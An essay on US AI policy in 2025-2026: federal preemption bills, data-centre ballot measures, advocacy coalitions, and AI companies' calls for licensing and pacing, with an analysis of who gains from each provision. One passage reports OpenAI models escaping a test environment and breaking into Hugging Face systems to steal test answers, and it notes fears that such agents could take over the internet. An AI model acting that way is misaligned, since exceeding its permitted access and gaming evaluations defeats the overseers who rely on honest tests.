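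*Congress Should Do Something* (2026), by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, gave the most careful assessment of the draft. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He expected courts to judge a state law by its effects rather than its stated subject. The Supreme Court had once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Similarly, a state's safety rule for chatbots might be struck down if a company could obey it only by changing how it trained its model. The draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing AI that impersonates a child in sexual conversations.

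Child-safety groups would therefore have lost laws they cared about in exchange for audits they had not asked for. Bullock thought that most safety groups, and several other opponents of the draft, would support or at least tolerate a narrower exchange, in which federal rules on catastrophic risk replaced only state rules on the same subject.

Other opponents were further from a deal. The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions answered with a "hard no", and Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, worried that audits could expose trade secrets. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

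Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, it overrides state laws on risk reports, audits and incident reporting by AI developers, but leaves consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. It also lets the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, called it a step in the right direction. According to Capitol Releases, the consumer-rights group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill. These statements come largely from *What They're Saying*, a release by Lori Trahan's office that left out the bill's critics.

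ARI was less satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the override would begin immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to set up. The sponsors had narrowed the override but also dropped its three-year limit, making it permanent. That is a serious drawback when the models are changing so quickly. If the audits prove too weak, states could not add stricter ones, and only Congress could fix the problem.

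The Senate worked on its own version. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes. It would also let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

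| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in the same text | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on risk reports, audits and incident reporting, with no expiry date | Similar rules, plus power to suspend a model | In committee |
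| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unsettled | Duty to prevent catastrophes, and power to block a release | Talks stalled before the election |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the FRONTIER Act's referral to committee on 23 July, and the bill has not moved since. Unless the present Congress passes it before the new one meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trahan will pursue independent testing and clearer liability for harm. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a must-pass bill, as Republicans tried to do with preemption.

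### Attempts to make the alliance last

In March 2026 many of the groups that had defeated the freeze, or others like them, tried to set out what they wanted in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its 34 principles cover subjects such as human control, concentration of power and corporate accountability. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, helped to coordinate it. Its signatories included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and faith groups, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). They called for labels on AI-generated content, criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, and a ban on legal personhood for AI.

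The declaration's breadth is impressive, but signing it required little of its supporters. They could endorse a principle without deciding who would enforce it or which other goals they would give up to get it. The dispute over the FRONTIER Act was about choices of this kind.

Conservatives also formed their own group, the Alliance for a Better Future, which brought together the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and others. It planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. The alliance called itself "pro-innovation" and concentrated on families and on keeping state protections. But it praised the FRONTIER Act, which overrides some state laws. The bill spares those protecting minors, so the alliance could support it without giving up its main cause. The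 advocacy group Humans First relied on popular pressure.

In spring 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the unions, led 40 organisations in a letter to Congress. Its *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists ARI and Encode among the signatories, alongside the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the western branch of the Writers Guild. The Future of Life Institute signed later. The letter dealt with surveillance at work, discrimination and lost livelihoods, and asked that federal law be "a floor, not a ceiling". It did not mention catastrophic risk, so the safety groups had endorsed their partners' demands without getting their own into the text.

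The allies also disagree about the danger itself. Roger McNamee, an investor and critic of the technology companies, told Woolf that a statistical process applied to stored data could not threaten human existence, and that companies talked about doom partly to raise money. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon, considers it blasphemous to try to build a mind greater than a human one. A group of Christian ministers told the White House in May 2025 that they wanted to accelerate the AI revolution responsibly, not slow it. All of them could oppose a law that left AI companies unregulated, but they would write very different rules to replace it.

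In Yandle's account, the bootleggers paid the politicians while the Baptists preached, but in the AI alliance much of the known money comes from the people worried about safety. ARI draws on donors focused on AI safety, some of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. The Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on advertising in five states. The churches, unions and populists contribute members and votes, which safety groups lack. This makes it a diverse coalition more than a mixed one, although performers and unions have incomes to protect. Safety donors should therefore have more say over the terms than they would with a rich industry partner, as long as their allies care more about having a law than about the details of its audits.

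### Data centres and their opponents

The campaign against data centres began with local grievances. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the first vote, in which Port Washington residents backed the measure by about two to one that April. The measure required voter approval for tax incentives for future projects, but the data centre campus that had provoked the vote remained.

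In November, 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 27 successful measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests, and several of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, about as much electricity as 20,000 average American homes. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

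Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that residents worried about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of land. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) also stressed pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. In rural areas, conservative ranchers and farmers have joined left-leaning environmental groups. In New Mexico, for example, farmers fear for their water rights while the Center for Biological Diversity is contesting well permits for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI.

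Ranchers and farmers are unusual among threatened industries because they compete with data centres for land and water, rather than with AI itself. A company that used less water or paid for its own power station might satisfy them completely. Some environmental groups would also accept data centres that ran on clean energy, and Michigan, Oregon and Minnesota have passed laws to protect their clean-energy targets. If companies made these changes, people who want less computing power for AI would lose much of their support.

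Unions are divided by trade. Construction unions want the work, and Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, found them lobbying for data centres in Congress and state legislatures. Their members also answer residents' complaints at packed council meetings, which technology executives rarely do. National leaders say membership is growing faster than ever. The letter to Congress on workers and AI did not mention data centres, probably because many construction unions belong to the AFL-CIO.

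#### Whether refusals reduce computing power

No one has yet measured well whether local refusals reduce AI computing power or just move it, but they probably move it. The United States has more than 19,000 municipalities, and 40 hostile votes cover about 0.2% of them. The North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) reports that at least 38 states offer tax incentives for data centres, so a developer turned away by one town will usually find another place that wants the investment. Five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026.

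Moving a project still delays it. Suppose companies plan to add 10 gigawatts of capacity a year, and towns refuse a tenth of it. If each refused project opens elsewhere a year late, the total stays 1 gigawatt behind the plan, which is about five weeks of building. If companies never build the refused projects, the gap grows by 1 gigawatt every year. Local bans therefore affect the pace of AI much more when so many places adopt them that developers run out of alternatives. Projects could also move abroad, where American safety rules might be harder to enforce.

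State limits would be harder to avoid than local ones, but they have also been much harder to win. In the spring, at least 11 states were considering a pause on new construction, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, which turned opponents towards local ballots, according to the lobbying firm MultiState. In New York, Governor Hochul ordered a one-year ban on large data centres. In North Carolina, legislators rewrote a bill that would have ended data centre subsidies so that it would end a tax exemption for solar energy instead, according to CBPP (2026), a think tank that studies state budgets.

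### Blocking laws and passing them

Mixed coalitions stopped two attempts at federal preemption but, by December 2026, had not passed any federal law on the most capable models. This seems to support the claim that such coalitions are better at blocking laws than passing them, but blocking is easier for everyone, because a federal bill normally needs a majority of the House, 60 senators and the president's signature, while its opponents need to win only once along the way. The AI companies' allies could not pass preemption either, despite having the president and Republican majorities in both chambers.

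Disagreement within the coalition may add to the difficulty. Laws that faced fewer obstacles help to separate the effect of disagreement from that of the obstacles. Restrictions on data centres passed easily on the ballot, where voters decided a single question by simple majority, even though ranchers and environmentalists wanted them for different reasons. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and Bullock noted that state laws had proved much easier to pass than federal ones. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, against sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes, but few businesses stood to lose from it.

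The FRONTIER Act partly supports the second explanation. Once its sponsors exempted child-safety laws, they won over several of the groups that had resisted preemption, though ARI still wanted changes. But the bill stalled before any of these groups had to vote, strike or spend heavily for it, so nobody knows how well the alliance would have survived a serious fight over amendments.

The 1 July vote still helped safety advocates considerably. California passed SB 53 that September, and New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. The ten-year freeze would have blocked all three. Some of the transparency rules in the June 2026 draft came almost word for word from SB 53. Each federal proposal after 2025 required more of developers in exchange for overriding state laws.

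Blocking also had a drawback. With no federal law in place, the government improvised in June 2026 by using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. The company had no clear procedure for contesting the decision. Bullock argued that doing nothing was no longer defensible.

Defeating a freeze once does not settle the matter. Austin's voters defended their fingerprint rule in 2016, and Texas overrode it a year later. Supporters of preemption can try again with every budget or defence bill. A permanent override would be very hard to repeal, because its defenders would then have the advantage of only needing to block legislation.

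## AI companies that ask for licensing or a slower pace

Unions, churches and conservative activists formed alliances in 2025 and 2026, mostly against the large AI companies, while several of those companies were asking for government restrictions on themselves.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source projects. IBM's witness at the same hearing preferred to regulate risky uses of AI through existing agencies.

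Licensing limits who may enter a market, and the economist George Stigler thought most industries wanted the state to impose such limits. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were stoking fears that AI could cause human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation against Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Neither critic was neutral, since Ng invested in AI start-ups and Meta was giving its models away.

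*Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged EU officials the year before not to treat general-purpose models like its own as "high-risk" under the AI Act. The company sought lighter duties in a law that legislators were already writing, whereas nobody had drafted the licence that Altman was asking Congress for.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy. The experts mostly feared that companies would bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics. These are informed opinions and do not measure what the companies achieved.

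Altman supported licensing in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The election of a president hostile to AI regulation explains the change better than the theory that he had wanted licences mainly to keep out rivals. OpenAI had more rivals by 2025, so that motive should have made him want licences more. Safety advocates who had built a campaign around his support would have lost their partner within two years.

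### Anthropic, the state laws and campaign money

Anthropic was a steadier supporter of regulation. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, the California transparency law, although it said it would have preferred federal rules. Anthropic (2025) argued that powerful AI would advance before Washington reached a consensus. Two industry groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress, opposed the bill, according to AINews' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

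A month later Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

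This answers the charge about start-ups but not the one about Anthropic's large competitors. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said that his company had tested its models for dangerous behaviour while growing fast and making a profit, so other large companies could do it too. A rule that requires such tests therefore raises costs for rivals that have skipped them but adds little to Anthropic's. The law also improves safety by making those rivals run the tests, so Anthropic's advantage alone does not make it a bad law.

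New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. After the governor negotiated changes, it also applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and required them to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it while continuing to ask for a federal law.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were the main backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It wanted one national framework for AI instead of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

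If strict rules benefited all the leading producers, their executives would be unlikely to pay to defeat them, so the spending suggests that Anthropic and its rivals expected different things from regulation. Anthropic's money also creates a problem for safety advocates, because opponents can now describe ARI, the group that campaigned against preemption, as part of Anthropic's network. Brad Carson, a former congressman, helped to found both ARI and Public First. ARI has nevertheless continued to take positions that the large companies dislike.

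### The calls to slow down

By June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had published plans for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), observed that OpenAI had described the override of state laws in much more detail than the danger thresholds, how to measure them, or which institutions would assess the models. Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

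Anthropic's plan would make it harder for a company to control its own inspector. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, each large developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing the most lenient. The plan would also have Congress override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

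The companies' warnings gained force in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which gathered more than 1,200 signatures within about a day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

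The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them did not want a pause but wanted the option of one. Outside experts said that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and that it would need a neutral body to verify that the others were slowing too.

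Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the whole internet. He proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others.

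Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed support within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about Amodei's essays. The warnings met political intransigence in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quoted Sacks as saying that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

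*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, and said the accord encouraged the rest of the industry to take steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

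#### The November essay and early December

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before release and whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to build the next one. Finally, developers could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds if safety had not kept up.

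Anthropic also took voluntary steps, which Amodei called experiments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It delayed the main training run for its next model from November until at least January and moved more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

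OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building smarter systems. Google DeepMind asked for limits on the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists Microsoft too. Terry (2026) nevertheless judged in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. By early December the companies agreed that limits were needed, but they had not agreed on a bill, and Congress had not passed one.

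### Anthropic's draft bill

In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Hashim's objections to its self-certified evaluators and its court requirement were part of a wider reaction. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied publicly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and strongly favours stricter limits, answered him point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

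Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to be able to block models quickly in an emergency, as they can act against dangerous workplaces, but also wanted to prevent abuse of that power. Mowshowitz thought the workplace comparison was unsuitable because losing control of an AI system might be irreversible. He wanted the government to stop the model first and let the company contest the order afterwards. He also pointed out that under workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order before the company has been notified.

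Anthropic has a legitimate worry after its experience with Fable 5, but it would also lose revenue whenever a model was blocked. Prompt court review after the order would protect the company against abuse without leaving a dangerous model running during the review.

Cimino also said that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk came from California's SB 53, which counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz replied that the threshold was a compromise with an industry that wanted it higher, and that the Hugging Face incident had since strengthened the case for lowering it. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider.

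The October draft seems to weaken an important protection in the June plan. Mowshowitz complained that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory would probably be the government's only source of information inside it, which Anthropic's assignment system was meant to prevent. Cimino said the draft did not include everything the company wanted to become law. Mowshowitz answered that a first draft shows what its sponsor is asking for, and worried that Anthropic would accept something even weaker.

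On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had co-sponsored SB 1047, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and that in February it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic took its voluntary steps 12 days after the statement. The statement may have encouraged them, but moving more than 100 staff and rescheduling a training run takes planning, so Anthropic was probably already working on some of them.

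### A needed partner, a cartel or too little

Defenders of working with the companies argue that no slowdown can happen without them, because outsiders cannot check a training run unless the developer lets them in, and lawmakers rarely understand the technology well enough to write the rules alone. California's experience gives this view some support, since SB 1047 failed against large developers' opposition and SB 53 became law with Anthropic's backing. But SB 53 was a much weaker bill, and its narrower terms may have mattered more than Anthropic's support. DuPont's change of sides in 1986 is a stronger precedent, because the treaty that followed became stricter over time.

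The companies' endorsement may now carry less weight than it did. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming a "monumental political liability". *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) found that few people trusted either the companies or the safety groups close to them. The companies may therefore be more useful for disclosing information than for bringing votes.

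Critics on both the left and the right see the calls for pacing as an attempt to form a cartel. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might simply want to "cement their market position and block new competitors." Olson reported that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere but that his proposals would also be good for his business. Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reported that Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

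Anthropic has since slowed down a little without permission, so Sacks had a point. Its own wait is 14 days, and Amodei would accept a legal wait of 60 to 90 days if rivals had to do the same. Investors did not treat either wait as a heavy burden. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. That would fit Baker's view, but the shares had been volatile since their first day, and one morning's price is weak evidence.

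The argument that a slowdown would freeze the leader's advantage holds only if the leader would otherwise lose it. But if AI systems speed up the building of their successors, the company with the best model may pull further ahead each month, and a slowdown could help its competitors. Nobody knows which is more likely, so it is unclear whether a slowdown would favour Anthropic.

A third group considers the companies' proposals far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver ought to stop, but raised the figure to 85 km/h after reading about the 14-day wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the acceleration Amodei concedes was too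 much to accept, because the standards Anthropic sets for others are still "woefully inadequate".

Arithmetic supports Häggström's view of the voluntary wait. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once AI began improving itself. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six legally required waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

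### Who would gain from each provision

The provisions in the companies' proposals differ a great deal in who would benefit, so a general accusation of regulatory capture doesn't help a legislator decide which ones to keep.

#### Revenue thresholds

The Great American AI Act draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act also varies its requirements with the developer's size. These thresholds address the usual complaint that start-ups can't bear the fixed costs of regulation. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a start-up with $100 million in revenue pays nothing, a company that has just reached $500 million pays 2% of its revenue, and one with $50 billion pays 0.02%. The largest companies can therefore gain an advantage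 only over the few developers just above the threshold.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train a very capable model and stay exempt. Legislators could close this gap by adding a second criterion based on a model's measured capabilities. That would bring some small companies back under the rules, so the government would need to help pay for testing to keep the rules from favouring large companies.

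#### Approval and waiting periods

Testing before release has the clearest safety purpose, because harm cannot be fully undone. It also favours companies that have the money to wait and know what reviewers want. An AI model that waited as long as the e-cigarette applications did would be obsolete by the end of its review.

Unpublished criteria increase the advantage. In June 2026 Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House in August but kept the rules private, and that smaller laboratories complained. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the rules. A reviewer with published criteria and a firm deadline could still stop a dangerous model but would have less room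 to favour the companies it knows well.

The evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic has named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator, but Olson reports that sceptics think the financial and personal ties between the two disqualify METR. If a public body assigned evaluators and paid them from a levy on all developers, that would answer much of this objection.

The effect of the waiting period depends largely on what "significantly more capable" is measured against. If regulators compare a model with the best one in the industry, only the leader has to wait, and its rivals catch up. American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader could lose much of its advantage in a wait of 60 to 90 days. If regulators compare each model with its developer's previous one, every company near the frontier waits in turn and their order stays roughly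 the same. Sacks's objection applies mainly to the second version.

#### Antitrust relief

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could well count as such a restraint. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". In *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Patriot Post columnist told the companies to stop pretending that they needed to suspend the law so they could "form a cartel".

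An agreement among AI companies to slow down could be very profitable even if nobody raised prices. Suppose four companies each spend $40 billion a year on better models, and none gains customers because all four improve together. If they agree to spend $30 billion each, each saves $10 billion and keeps its customers, who get slower progress for the same money. This kind of cooperation can also work against safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

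Antitrust relief that lets AI companies agree to slow down has a real safety purpose, because a company that expects its rivals to race has a strong reason to race as well. It also needs tighter limits than any other provision. Congress could model it on the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The government used the act in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. These agreements expire after five years unless the government renews them. An AI version could expire sooner, cover only the pace of capability research, and exclude prices, customers and wages. The companies should also have to publish what they agreed.

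#### Limits on open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the copies, so a rule that lets the government stop a model after release cannot work for open-weight models. A strict test before release would burden their developers most. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies that sell access to closed models would gain, since they would face less competition from open models, which are usually cheaper.

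Olson notes that Chinese start-ups made most of the best open models, and that some American companies use them to save money. China was unlikely to join a voluntary slowdown, so he thought any attempt to control AI might lead to restrictions on Chinese models. A ban on those models would do more than any other provision to make a pacing agreement resemble a cartel, because it would remove many of the suppliers that customers could switch to in a slowdown. Legislators could limit the gain to closed developers by publishing a danger threshold based on what a model can do, applying it to open and closed models alike, and leaving open models below it unrestricted. Opponents of restrictions also have commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models.

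#### Preemption

A single federal rule that overrides state laws spares every developer operating nationwide the cost of complying with several sets of rules, so start-ups benefit as well as leading companies. The safety case for such a rule is weak unless it is stricter than the state laws. Leading companies gain most from an override that is immediate and permanent, like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Most of that advantage would disappear if the override had an expiry date and did not take effect until qualified evaluators existed.

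On this provision, Anthropic has moved towards its critics. In October Cimino defended a narrow override and pointed out that the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and ordinary liability to the states. He also promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and for a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that following the law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, one of the draft's harshest critics, strongly agreed with both positions. Anthropic had not published a revised draft by early December, so critics could not yet check whether the text reflected the new position.
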